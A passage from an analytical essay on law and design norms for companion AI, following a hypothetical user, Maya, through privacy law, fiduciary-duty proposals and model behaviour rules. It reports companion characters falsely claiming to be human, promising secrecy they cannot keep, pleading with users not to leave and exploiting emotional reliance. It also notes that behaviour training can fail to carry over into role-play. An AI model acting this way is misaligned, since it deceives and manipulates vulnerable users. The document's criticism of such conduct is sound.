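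Teo and colleagues object more broadly that the law usually identifies vulnerable people in advance by their group, capacities or situation, whereas someone may become vulnerable through the relationship with a companion. Maya was not attached to Theo when she signed up, so the provider could not have identified her as dependent on him that evening. The harm may also build up over months, with no single message that clearly caused it. State laws are similarly limited because their rules against emotional manipulation mostly protect minors, although MultiState notes that some states apply restrictions to everyone to avoid checking ages.

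This objection is strongest against fixed lists of vulnerable groups. The AI Act is more flexible, since Article 5 covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. Teo and colleagues also acknowledge that the European Commission's guidelines recognise harm that accumulates over time, though they find little guidance on how to assess it. Trials lasting a few weeks cannot show how many users become dependent over several months, so regulators have little evidence for deciding when ordinary attachment has become a foreseeable risk.

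Older consumer law may fit Maya better. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive selling. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. This depends on what had happened to Maya and what the company knew, so she would not need to belong to a recognised vulnerable group. The directive also does not require significant harm of the kind the AI Act does. If a provider offered her an expensive plan because she had relapsed, she would have a plausible complaint.

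### What regulators have done with existing law

Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR against Replika before most laws on companion AI existed. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority faulted Luka's privacy policy and found that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing and had no age checks, even though it claimed to exclude children. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. The case shows that a general privacy law can apply to a companion AI without mentioning one, but the fine came more than two years after the order.

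Kentucky similarly used state law to sue Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state against an AI chatbot. The state alleges that the company deceived users by "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model without their consent. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model through further training. The state also alleges that the company collected children's emotional disclosures and used them to improve its model and earn subscription revenue.

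Kentucky's suit doesn't depend entirely on a broken promise, because the state pleads its claims in several ways. The deception claim concerns what the company told users or concealed from them. The unfairness claim concerns harm that people could not reasonably avoid, even if the company had disclosed the practice. Kentucky also relies on a state privacy law that treats data from known children under 13 as sensitive, and it wants the company to give up the profits. These are still allegations. Most of the claims about data concern children, so a victory for Kentucky might do little for an adult like Maya.

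In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, how they make money from engagement, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Users cannot get this information for themselves. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

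In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas are not findings that either company did anything wrong.

The case for relying on existing law is that it already applies to new products, while a companion statute depends on a definition that a company may be able to design around. In a Bloomberg Government article, lawyers at O'Melveny call Kentucky's complaint a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. General laws also avoid the need to decide whether an assistant becomes a companion when someone starts confiding in it.

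But a ban on deception works best when a company has made a specific promise. A company that reserves the right to use chats for "any purpose", as Linky and Nomi do, is harder to accuse of deception than one that breaks a promise of confidentiality. Making a specific promise could therefore expose a company to more legal risk than staying vague. The GDPR reduces this problem by requiring a stated purpose and a legal basis, and supporters of a duty of loyalty would reduce it by restricting what a company may do even with consent. US unfairness law can also apply without a broken promise, but a regulator has to prove harm.

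New statutes can make enforcement easier by letting individuals sue. SB 243 allows anyone injured by a violation to claim at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Washington's and Oregon's laws will also allow private suits, with fixed minimum damages in Oregon, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, an analysis from a privacy professionals' association. New York leaves enforcement of its companion law to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day under the New York State Legislature's *Enforcement* (2025). But individuals can sue only over duties the law contains, so Maya could not use SB 243 to challenge training on her chats.

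Maya would also need to know that something had happened. She can see and screenshot any claim by Theo to be human, but if the provider used her relapse to time an offer, she would see only an advert. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that Character Technologies had data about risks to vulnerable users that neither the public nor the government could obtain. A lawsuit can force a company to produce such records, but the person suing usually needs some evidence of wrongdoing before a court lets the case get that far.

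## Should companies owe a fiduciary duty to users who confide in their AI?

Most of the laws that might help Maya forbid particular acts, such as selling her messages or letting Theo pass as human. A fiduciary duty would instead require the provider to act in her interests when it used what she had told it, even in situations no legislature foresaw. Doctors, lawyers and trustees already have such duties, and several legal scholars want to extend them to AI companies.

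### Why the law binds doctors and lawyers

A patient who needs an operation tells the surgeon private things, depends on the surgeon's judgement and cannot check the work. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person relies on another whose interests may differ. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) describes how, without a legal duty, a dishonest doctor could sell a patient expensive treatments that do no good, and the patient would have no way of knowing. A contract would not help much, because the patient would have to know in advance which treatments to rule out.

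The law demands more of fiduciaries than of ordinary sellers. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for his training company TeachPrivacy, cites a 1928 ruling in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place".

That standard includes a duty of care, which concerns the quality of the work, and a duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests the work serves. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the law firm ZwillGen, illustrates the difference with medical examples. A surgeon who makes a preventable error may breach the duty of care, while a doctor who lets payments influence the choice of treatment may breach the duty of loyalty. Fiduciaries must also keep confidences, and outsiders who induce them to break one can be liable. Solove cites a 1965 case in which a court held an insurance company liable for getting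 a doctor to betray a patient's confidence.

A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without harming the client. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. A duty of loyalty could therefore cover betrayals that fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation because they don't meet its requirement of significant harm.

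Maya is in much the same position as the patient, except that she did not go to Theo for professional expertise, and he has no license to give it. The proposals for AI differ on how much these differences matter.

### From platforms to companions

The legal scholar Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online services already had fiduciary relationships with their users, and Solove argued in 2004 that companies holding personal data should have them. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, made the idea influential through work including *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Uber have special power over the people whose information they collect, and should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines, the Data Care Act, but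 it did not become law.

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, distinguish two meanings of loyalty. For a lawyer, loyalty mostly means obedience, because the client decides even when the lawyer thinks the decision is a mistake. For a trustee who manages an orphaned teenager's money, it means serving the teenager's best interests, so the trustee may refuse to buy a sports car and pay for education instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the second meaning for technology companies, because most users know much less than the company and have little power over it. The duty would mainly forbid companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests.

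Richards and Hartzog would impose this duty when a company invites people's trust and controls their data and online experience, and those people expose their vulnerabilities believing they won't be harmed. Maya's case fits these conditions better than an ordinary web search does. Her app offers her a confidant, generates everything Theo says, and keeps a record of the relapse she has hidden from her family.

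*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that Balkin's version failed because it targeted digital platforms, which lack a defined purpose and whose users do not delegate much to them or trust them as a patient trusts a doctor. By contrast, companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems cultivate that kind of trust. Whether a company owed fiduciary duties would depend on how it marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. Marks thinks courts could apply this test now, without new legislation, and should not let companies disclaim the duties in their terms of service.

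On this view, a chatbot's words can help create a duty. When a Character.AI "therapist" promised to keep a user's secrets, the company could have dismissed the promise as fiction. Under Marks's test, the promise would be evidence that the product had cultivated trust, and the company would be responsible for that trust because it offered the product to users. An assistant that never claimed to be a confidant would be a harder case, even if a user treated it as one.

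Erickson similarly argues that companies take on responsibilities when they design chatbots to seem like attentive advisers, and treats fiduciary duty as both a legal rule and a guide to design. For example, a chatbot might ask about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation or, before discussing a loan, disclose that its maker takes money from payday lenders. Solove thinks fiduciary duties are most needed in healthcare and therapy, where chatbots are beginning to do part of a doctor's job without a doctor's training, licence or duties.

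The proposals closest to legislation concern AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing money. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to give the companies behind these agents a duty of loyalty with four requirements:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
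- Use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use, such as training.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would fall on companies because software has no assets to pay damages with. It would apply only within the scope of an agent's authority to act for a user. This limit follows a 1974 US law on employee benefits, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

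Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which he published as a draft in June, is stricter in one respect. It would forbid agents to use people's data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or other secondary commercial purposes, even with their consent. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft as an e-commerce consumer protection measure. It covers software that a user authorises to deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers.

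Theo would probably fall outside both proposals because he only listens and replies. If the app later let him order Maya's groceries, the provider might owe her a duty of loyalty when handling her shopping list, but not when using what it knows about her relapse. That limit makes sense for a law about agents that spend people's money, but it leaves out companies that could exploit what they know about a user without acting for them.

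### What each duty would forbid in Maya's case

Marks's version of the duty of loyalty would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. The provider could still charge Maya for the app, as a lawyer charges a client. But it could not use her relapse to time an offer of a more expensive plan, or take a commission from a lender for having Theo recommend a loan. It would also have trouble justifying it if Theo pleaded with her to stay when she said goodnight.

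The duty of care would require competence that matches what the provider built the system to do and what it can do. If the provider offered only companionship, Theo would not have to be as good as an addiction counsellor. But the provider can foresee that some users will talk about drinking, so it could breach the duty by releasing Theo without checking whether he would tell someone in recovery that one glass is fine. If the provider learned that he would and did nothing because agreeable replies sold more subscriptions, it would probably breach the duty of loyalty as well.

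A duty of confidentiality would stop the provider from disclosing Maya's chats, or making money from them, without authorisation. The provider could not pass them to advertisers or, arguably, transfer them to a new owner without asking her. The duty would not necessarily keep the chats out of her custody case, because a duty to keep a secret does not by itself create a privilege, and Theo would still not be the kind of licensed professional Judge Rakoff had in mind.

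### Can a company be loyal to users and to shareholders?

The legal scholar David Pozen, who criticised Balkin's proposal with Lina Khan, called it "flawed—likely beyond repair" in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019). Khan and Pozen point out that the directors of a public company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, so owing duties to both could leave directors with divided loyalties. They also doubt that Facebook could put users first without dismantling its business of targeted advertising, a step Balkin had explicitly ruled out requiring.

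Legal scholar Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that Khan and Pozen significantly overstate the conflict between duties to users and duties to shareholders. Existing practice in healthcare and finance supports him. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that duties to patients and clients in these fields coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

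Corporate law also requires some care with data. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue that directors' existing duties under Delaware law include making sure that the company's use of data does not expose it to foreseeable legal liability. Maya could not enforce these duties, because directors owe them to the corporation, not to its users. But if a statute required loyalty to users, betraying them would expose the company to such liability, so directors' duty to the company would include making sure it obeyed the statute.

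The objection about business models is stronger, but it applies to some products more than others. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook has little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. Maya pays for Theo herself, so her provider's interests are closer to hers, though the provider still profits if she finds it hard to leave. A company that funds a free chatbot with adverts could not remain loyal to its users while using their confidences to choose the adverts.

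Such a company might have to give up some revenue, but it could survive. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to get users' consent before tracking them across other apps. Serwin and colleagues report that Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 because of the change, and that it rebuilt its advertising systems to rely less on individual data. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to push providers of AI agents towards subscriptions and flat fees. The business-model objection therefore defeats any duty of loyalty that still permits advertising based on individual data, but it doesn't defeat fiduciary duties in general.

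Khan and Pozen's comparison with doctors is a better argument against Balkin's original proposal than against a duty for companion AIs. A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook could connect people without tracking them. Theo, like a doctor, needs to know about Maya's relapse to talk to her about it. Khan and Pozen also object that clients normally understand the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, while surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it classifies their interests and traits. Maya has not read her provider's terms either. But users' ignorance is a reason to avoid relying on their consent, and the best-interests version of loyalty relies on consent much less.

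### Who decides what is good for Maya?

Suppose Maya starts talking to Theo, a companion AI, for two hours every night. The habit may comfort her, or it may replace calls to her sister. Trials of companion chatbots do not settle which is more likely, so a company with a duty to promote her best interests would not know whether to encourage or discourage the habit. A court would have the same difficulty when judging the company's decision afterwards.

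Richards and Hartzog address vagueness partly through presumptions, under which the law could treat certain practices as disloyal unless the company showed otherwise. Legislators could also add specific rules for particular settings. A court would not have to decide how much companionship is healthy before concluding that a provider should not use a user's relapse to sell a subscription. A duty not to exploit users therefore avoids much of the vagueness that is a serious problem for a duty to improve their lives.

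A best-interests duty could also become paternalistic. Under such a duty, Theo might keep mentioning Maya's drinking despite her request to stop. Richards and Hartzog's comparison with an orphaned teenager is awkward here, because Maya is 43 and entitled to make bad decisions.

Erickson replies that a fiduciary chatbot should behave like a trusted adviser rather than a moral authority. If asked about the best vape, it could warn of the health risks and still answer, and it could refuse only egregious requests, such as those involving illegal acts. How far it should go might depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it builds up slowly, and whether it affects anyone else. Erickson concedes that these judgements would depend on context. The draft AI AGENT Act has a similar tension. It forbids agents both to cause foreseeable harm and to depart from the user's directions, but a user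 may direct an agent to do something foreseeably harmful.

A narrower duty would avoid most of this difficulty. A lawyer can follow a client's unwise instructions and still be loyal, but not while secretly taking money from the other side. The law could likewise stop the provider from using what it knows about Maya's drinking to profit at her expense, without requiring the provider to decide whether she should drink. Paternalism is a reason to reject a duty that lets companies overrule adults, which this one would not do.

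### Would free speech law allow it?

In the United States, a limit on how a company uses information can count as a limit on its speech. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries* discusses two cases that worry supporters of privacy laws. In *US West v. FCC*, a court recognised a free speech interest in using customers' information for marketing. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Supreme Court applied a demanding constitutional test to a privacy law that restricted the use of information for marketing but allowed other uses.

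Balkin proposed fiduciary duties partly to get around this problem. He argued that information fiduciaries have a special relationship with the people whose information they hold, so the First Amendment lets the government regulate them more than other businesses. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), he wrote that governments could treat social media companies as information fiduciaries without violating free speech guarantees. Based on the Supreme Court's recent free speech decisions, Khan and Pozen think this advantage is "probably chimerical".

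Even if they are right, this is not a reason to prefer a narrower privacy law, because a statute that banned only advertising uses of chats would resemble the law in *Sorrell* more than a duty covering every use would. The risk of a free speech challenge also varies between duties. A rule against passing on Maya's chats resembles the confidentiality that already binds her doctor. A duty of care that made the provider liable for Theo's advice seems riskier because it would regulate the content of his replies.

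### Breaches that no user can see

Maya could not tell an offer timed to her relapse from an ordinary advert. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that users typically cannot see breaches of loyalty, and that each person's loss is usually small. If a company used what it knew about a million users to overcharge each of them $5, it would gain $5 million, but few of them would sue over $5. ZwillGen says loyalty is harder to audit than accuracy, because auditors can learn less about it from outcomes alone.

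This is the most serious objection, because it applies to narrow duties as well as broad ones. It shows that a right to sue would not be enough, but not that the duty is wrong. Warner's draft tries to make agents easier to check by requiring them to keep real-time records of what they do for a user and show those records on request. The FTC would enforce the act, counting each affected user as a separate violation when it set fines. The draft would also let independent bodies certify agents and assess them periodically.

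These provisions would need changes to work for a companion. Maya already has a record of what Theo said, but she has no record of how the provider used her chats, such as which information it drew on when it decided to show her the offer. A law would have to make providers keep that second record and let outsiders inspect it. Otherwise the duty would mainly deter companies that feared a leak or a whistleblower.

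### Would the duty make hoarding respectable?

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen worry that fiduciary language will make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead lawmakers to abandon stronger regulation. A company that presents itself as the guardian of its users' secrets may find it easier to justify keeping so many. Pozen notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had sounded supportive of Balkin's idea, which might suggest that Facebook did not expect it to hurt the company much. A duty of loyalty also would not protect Maya's chats from a hacker or prevent the company from going bankrupt.

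The law could reduce this danger by limiting what companies collect as well as how they use it. Warner's draft would let an agent collect only the data reasonably necessary for the services a user delegates to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would combine the fiduciary duty they propose with a federal privacy law that limits data collection more widely. Khan and Pozen therefore give a good reason not to substitute a fiduciary duty for other regulation, but their argument does not rule out using both.

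### Rules instead of a general duty

An alternative is to ban specific uses of chats. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, would protect users of all chatbots, so nobody would have to decide whether Theo was a friend, an adviser or a therapist. Companies would need adults' affirmative consent to train on their chats, and could not charge more or offer worse service to anyone who refused. They generally could not keep chats for more than five years, and users could sue over violations of the privacy rules. According to EPIC, which helped write the model, two members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026.

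| What the provider might do | Under fiduciary duties | Under the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Use Maya's chats to choose a lender's advert for her | Disloyal | Banned |
| Offer her a more expensive plan because she has relapsed | Disloyal | Banned if the provider relied on an emotional profile |
| Transfer her chats to a new owner without asking | Arguably a breach of confidentiality | Apparently banned, since the ban on selling chats has no exception for company sales |
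| Let Theo promise that her chats are confidential | The promise could help to create a duty | Banned |
| Let Theo tell her that one drink is fine | A breach of care if the provider should have prevented it | No specific ban, but the company might be liable if she came to harm |

The second row shows a gap that a list of rules can leave. The model bill defines an advertisement as something a company shows in return for payment or another benefit from the brand it promotes, so the provider's offer of its own subscription would not obviously count. A separate rule limits emotional profiling, which the bill defines as processing data to infer, classify or designate someone's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. But a provider could let a model learn that Maya tends to buy things after midnight and argue that it never assessed her emotions. A duty of loyalty would be harder to avoid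 this way because it would cover any use of her information against her interests.

A company can tell much more easily whether it has sold a chat than whether it has been disloyal. Specific rules are also easier to enforce than a fiduciary duty, since a regulator can look for a forbidden transfer without judging anyone's best interests.

As a second approach, ZwillGen suggests that regulators could prohibit payment arrangements that set a developer's income against users' interests. An inspector could find a commission from a lender in the company's accounts without understanding the model. But such bans cannot remove every bad incentive, because someone has to pay for the app. If Maya pays by the month, the provider benefits when she finds it hard to leave. Banning all adverts would also hurt people who can afford only a free chatbot, so banning only adverts targeted using private chats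 would be easier to justify.

Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, draws on family law instead. Family law treats attachment as good for people but also as a source of vulnerability, especially when the other party has more power. It therefore protects children more strictly than adults, and it lets courts divide property in a divorce so that a spouse who gave up earnings to raise children does not lose out. Huntington argues that if the state leaves such an imbalance alone, it is choosing to leave power with the stronger side, which in the case of companion AI is the company.

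The practical lessons are clearest for children and therapy. The state licenses people who sell therapy, but it does not regulate a friend who offers advice about depression. Huntington would set standards for companies that market chatbots as therapists, such as requiring evidence that their methods work. Children might need age limits, or designs that make a companion seem less human. Lighter measures such as warning labels may be more appropriate for adults, who have a stronger claim to run their own lives.

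Family law also shows how hard it is to regulate an unhealthy relationship. Only a minority of US states explicitly recognise emotional abuse between partners, partly because it is difficult to define and prove. Proof may be easier with an AI companion, because the company has a transcript. But family law generally doesn't regulate friendships, as Huntington acknowledges, and Theo is closer to a friend than to a spouse or a therapist. The lessons of family law would therefore help a teenager, or someone using a therapy app, more than they would help Maya.

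These alternatives deal well with abuses that lawmakers can already describe. A narrow duty of loyalty could cover the rest. It would bar a company that invites people to confide in its AI from using what they say against their interests for its own gain, even if its terms of service allowed it. Maya would have to prove only that the provider had exploited her relapse to sell her something, not that Theo was bad for her. Product liability could still cover the quality of Theo's advice, as could licensing if the provider marketed him as a therapist. None of the objections defeats a duty this narrow, although the duty would achieve little without inspection.

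## How should a companion AI behave with what it knows?

A duty of loyalty would stop Maya's provider from profiting at her expense, but it would not determine most of what Theo should say to her. Theo could hurt her by promising secrecy or by mentioning her drinking at a bad time, even if the company gained nothing. Some developers publish rules for such replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) covers honesty, emotional closeness and how to say goodbye, with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI called the document its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

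### Honesty about secrecy and about being an AI

Suppose Maya is about to mention her relapse for the first time and asks Theo whether he can keep a secret. If he said yes, he would be making the same empty promise as the Character.AI characters. A short, truthful answer would be that he will not tell anyone she knows, but the company stores the chat, some of its staff may be able to read it, and a court could order the company to hand it over. The provider would have to put these facts in Theo's instructions, since a model has no other reliable source for its provider's current policy.

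By default, OpenAI forbids its models from withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, which seems to include telling users that a company is storing their confession. But in one of OpenAI's approved examples, a user tells the chatbot that it is their favourite AI and asks it not to tell the others. The reply begins, "Your secret's safe with me!" This is harmless as a joke, but the same words would be a false assurance after Maya's confession.

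Maya has told nobody else, and an honest reply about courts may stop her from telling Theo too. But she asked because the answer mattered to her decision, so Theo should answer briefly and kindly, without misleading her to get her to confide in him.

Some companions even claim to be human. In *The Ticker Tape*, an essay for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips quotes the answers seven characters gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. The assistant Pi said it was an AI, and a character on the app Nastia called itself "not quite human". The other five claimed to be human, at least in part. Another Nastia character said it was "fully flesh and blood", and one on Kindroid said it was "born human". On Character.AI, a time traveller and an imitation of Oscar Wilde both said they were human. A character on Nomi said it thought it was human, but when Phillips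 asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it replied that it was a Nomi and could not say whether it was an AI.

Seven characters are too few to show how common such claims are, and some of them were playing openly fictional roles. The second Nastia character is harder to excuse, because nothing in its reply suggested a fantasy, and it asked whether the user had been "talking to some sketchy characters lately".

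A companion character's claim to be human doesn't prove that a company told it to lie. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes how Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Anthropic argues that models tend to behave like humans even when developers don't train them to. If so, a provider that wants its characters to admit they are AI has to train or instruct them to do so.

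Maya knows that Theo is software, but on a bad night she might still ask, "Are you really there?" A blunt denial could feel like abandonment. Theo could tell her that he is an AI and will answer whenever she writes, which is true and reassuring. If she asked as part of a story she had set up, he could answer in character. When he can't tell whether she is playing, he should step out of the story, because interrupting a game does less harm than deceiving someone who sincerely wants to know.

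### What Theo reveals and what he asks

A companion should tell users, when they ask, what it has stored and inferred about them. Suppose Maya asks Theo what he knows about her, and her record includes a guess that she will relapse again. Hearing this might discourage her, and the guess may be wrong. But if Theo keeps it from her, it can keep shaping his replies and she can't correct it. He should present it as a guess, explain what it rests on and ask whether it seems right. He should also warn her that his answer may be incomplete, because the FORGETMENOT audit found that chatbots often left out stored facts when asked a general question.

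Published rules can allow a model to withhold such guesses. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets its models keep this hidden chain of thought private, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the text may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules. An inference about Maya that appeared only in this reasoning might never reach her. A developer could keep the reasoning private but still require the model to disclose, on request, any conclusion about the user that affected its reply.

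Contextual integrity would also limit Theo to using what Maya confides in ways that fit why she shared it. This is difficult when she asks him to help draft a statement about her home life for the custody court. If Theo includes the relapse, her husband could learn of it before she notices it in the draft, but if he omits it without comment, she might sign a statement that misleads the court. He should leave it out, tell her he has done so, and suggest that she ask her lawyer what she must disclose. Reminding Maya of her own secret does not reveal it to anyone else. OpenAI similarly tells its models to treat material as confidential when they are unsure, and to consider who will receive private information before sending it on a user's behalf.

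Theo also shouldn't ask for more than he needs in order to help. If Maya writes that she has been drinking again tonight, he has good reason to ask how much she has had and whether her son is with her, but not which bar she went to or who was there. A practical test is whether any answer would change what he says next. OpenAI wants a model's questions to serve the user's goals and "not merely to keep the conversation going". But people also feel heard when someone asks about their evening, so this norm should limit only what Theo asks for, and Maya can still tell him the whole story if she wants to.

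### When remembering helps but mentioning hurts

Suppose Maya asks Theo to suggest a champagne for her sister's birthday dinner. He remembers the relapse, and she has not mentioned it tonight.

Two of OpenAI's guidelines conflict on this question. Under one, models should not make unsolicited personal comments, such as telling a student that the television must make it hard to concentrate. Under the other, they should briefly point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. In the approved example, someone wants a letter resigning from their job the next day, and the model first reminds them that they had been saving for a home. OpenAI gives both guidelines the same authority. The examples suggest that a model should speak up when the stakes are high and what it remembers is directly relevant to the request.

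By that reasoning, Theo should mention the relapse. But drinking carries a stigma that saving for a house does not, and Maya might conclude that he now sees her mainly as someone who drinks. Her sister could also be looking at the screen, and Theo couldn't tell.

He could instead suggest only alcohol-free wines without explaining why. That would avoid embarrassing her, but he would be steering her for a hidden reason, and OpenAI lists concealing relevant facts among the ways a model can wrongly steer someone. A better answer would recommend a champagne and a good alcohol-free alternative for guests who aren't drinking. Any host could use that advice, and it reveals nothing. If Maya asked whether he had been thinking of her, he should admit it.

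If Maya asked about taking sleeping pills, Theo should bring up her drinking directly, because combining the two can kill. The more serious and immediate the danger, the stronger the case for mentioning something painful. For less dangerous situations, Theo could ask Maya when she first confides in him whether she would like him to raise the subject in future. This would be one way to follow Erickson's suggestion that chatbots explain the trade-off between personalisation and privacy.

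A different approach suits concerns that develop slowly. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional overreliance in only 9.8% of users' messages and recommend that companions respond to recurring patterns instead of isolated signs. Theo should not comment on one late night, but he might say something if Maya cancelled plans with her sister several weeks in a row.

### Selling, staying and leaving

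A provider should never use a user's known weakness to sell them something. But suppose Maya's app has a paid plan that includes sessions with a human addiction counsellor. Telling her about it after a relapse might help her and also earn the company money. If she asks for help, Theo could mention the plan alongside free services and tell her that his provider would profit from it. He shouldn't raise it just because she is having a bad night. Erickson would also have chatbots disclose conflicts of interest that come from ownership, so Grok could warn users who ask about Elon Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about him. A chatbot could also decline to advise when a conflict of interest is serious enough.

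Businesses that build their own apps on OpenAI's models can ask for much less candour. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." In another, a customer service chatbot keeps secret an instruction to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds. A companion app could likewise tell its persona to sound sympathetic when users try to cancel, and to keep that instruction private. OpenAI separately commits to preventing the use of its models for manipulation, but it would still have to decide when sympathetic language puts pressure on users to stay.

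When a user says goodbye, OpenAI wants the model to just say goodbye back. Even "Is there anything else I can help you with?" counts as a violation. This standard is far stricter than the behaviour De Freitas and colleagues found in most of the companion apps they audited. But if Maya signs off just after writing that she can't see the point of tomorrow, Theo should prolong the chat for her sake by asking her directly whether she is thinking of suicide. If she is not in danger, he should let her go, and the provider should not count the extra minutes as a success.

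*Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on US regulation of AI companions, argues that a companion which recognises vulnerability and responds with support can gradually weaken a user's defences. The report does not test this experimentally, but if it is right, replies that each seem caring could together deepen dependence. It calls for "protective friction", which might mean a pause before another hour of conversation at two in the morning. Providers should be free to slow heavy use in this way, but they should not be free to make cancelling harder, because that kind of friction would harm users.

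Users should also be able to make a companion forget things easily, even when this removes a protection. If Maya is ashamed of her relapse and asks Theo to forget it, he may later fail to warn her about sleeping pills. He should explain this risk once and then delete the information. Erickson would also let users opt for conversations that disappear after a set time, so they don't have to remember to delete them.

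### What developers' rules guarantee

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. The table shows how that ranking would apply if Maya's provider had built Theo on one of OpenAI's models.

| OpenAI's rule | Level | Could the app's provider override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not undermine the user's human relationships or initiate undue emotional closeness | Root | No |
| Do not share private information without authorisation | Root | No |
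| Do not lie | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not pretend to be human or to have feelings | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not flatter the user or agree just to please them | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not make unprompted personal comments | Guideline | Yes, and context alone can override it |
| Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | Yes, and context alone can override it |

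OpenAI's root rule on relationships is demanding for a companion. In OpenAI's example of a violation, the AI tells a user with romantic feelings that it sees them as nobody else could, a reply some companion users would welcome. The rules on honesty are easier to override, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

Anthropic is stricter about claims to be human. Its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why, allows businesses to give Claude another name and personality, but the version published in January 2026 prohibits Claude from denying that it is an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude should offer emotional support while helping people find other sources of support. It also forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses, and treats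 influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. For memory, Anthropic relies partly on a product setting, the opt-in for sensitive topics.

Companion providers' terms often focus more on what the company may do with a chat than on how a persona should treat a user. Linky and Nomi reserve broad rights over users' data, and Replika advises against deleting memories, but Maya could not learn from any of this whether her companion may plead with her to stay.

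A model may not follow even a good rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore learn to say goodbye politely as an assistant and still plead with users to stay when it plays a jealous boyfriend.

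Anthropic found that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching it the principles behind that behaviour could work better. Developers therefore have a reason to explain to a model why secrecy matters to people like Maya, but outsiders would still need to test how the model behaves in a long relationship.

### When should a confidence be broken?

Keeping a confidence can put someone else in danger. US law on therapists has dealt with this problem since a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

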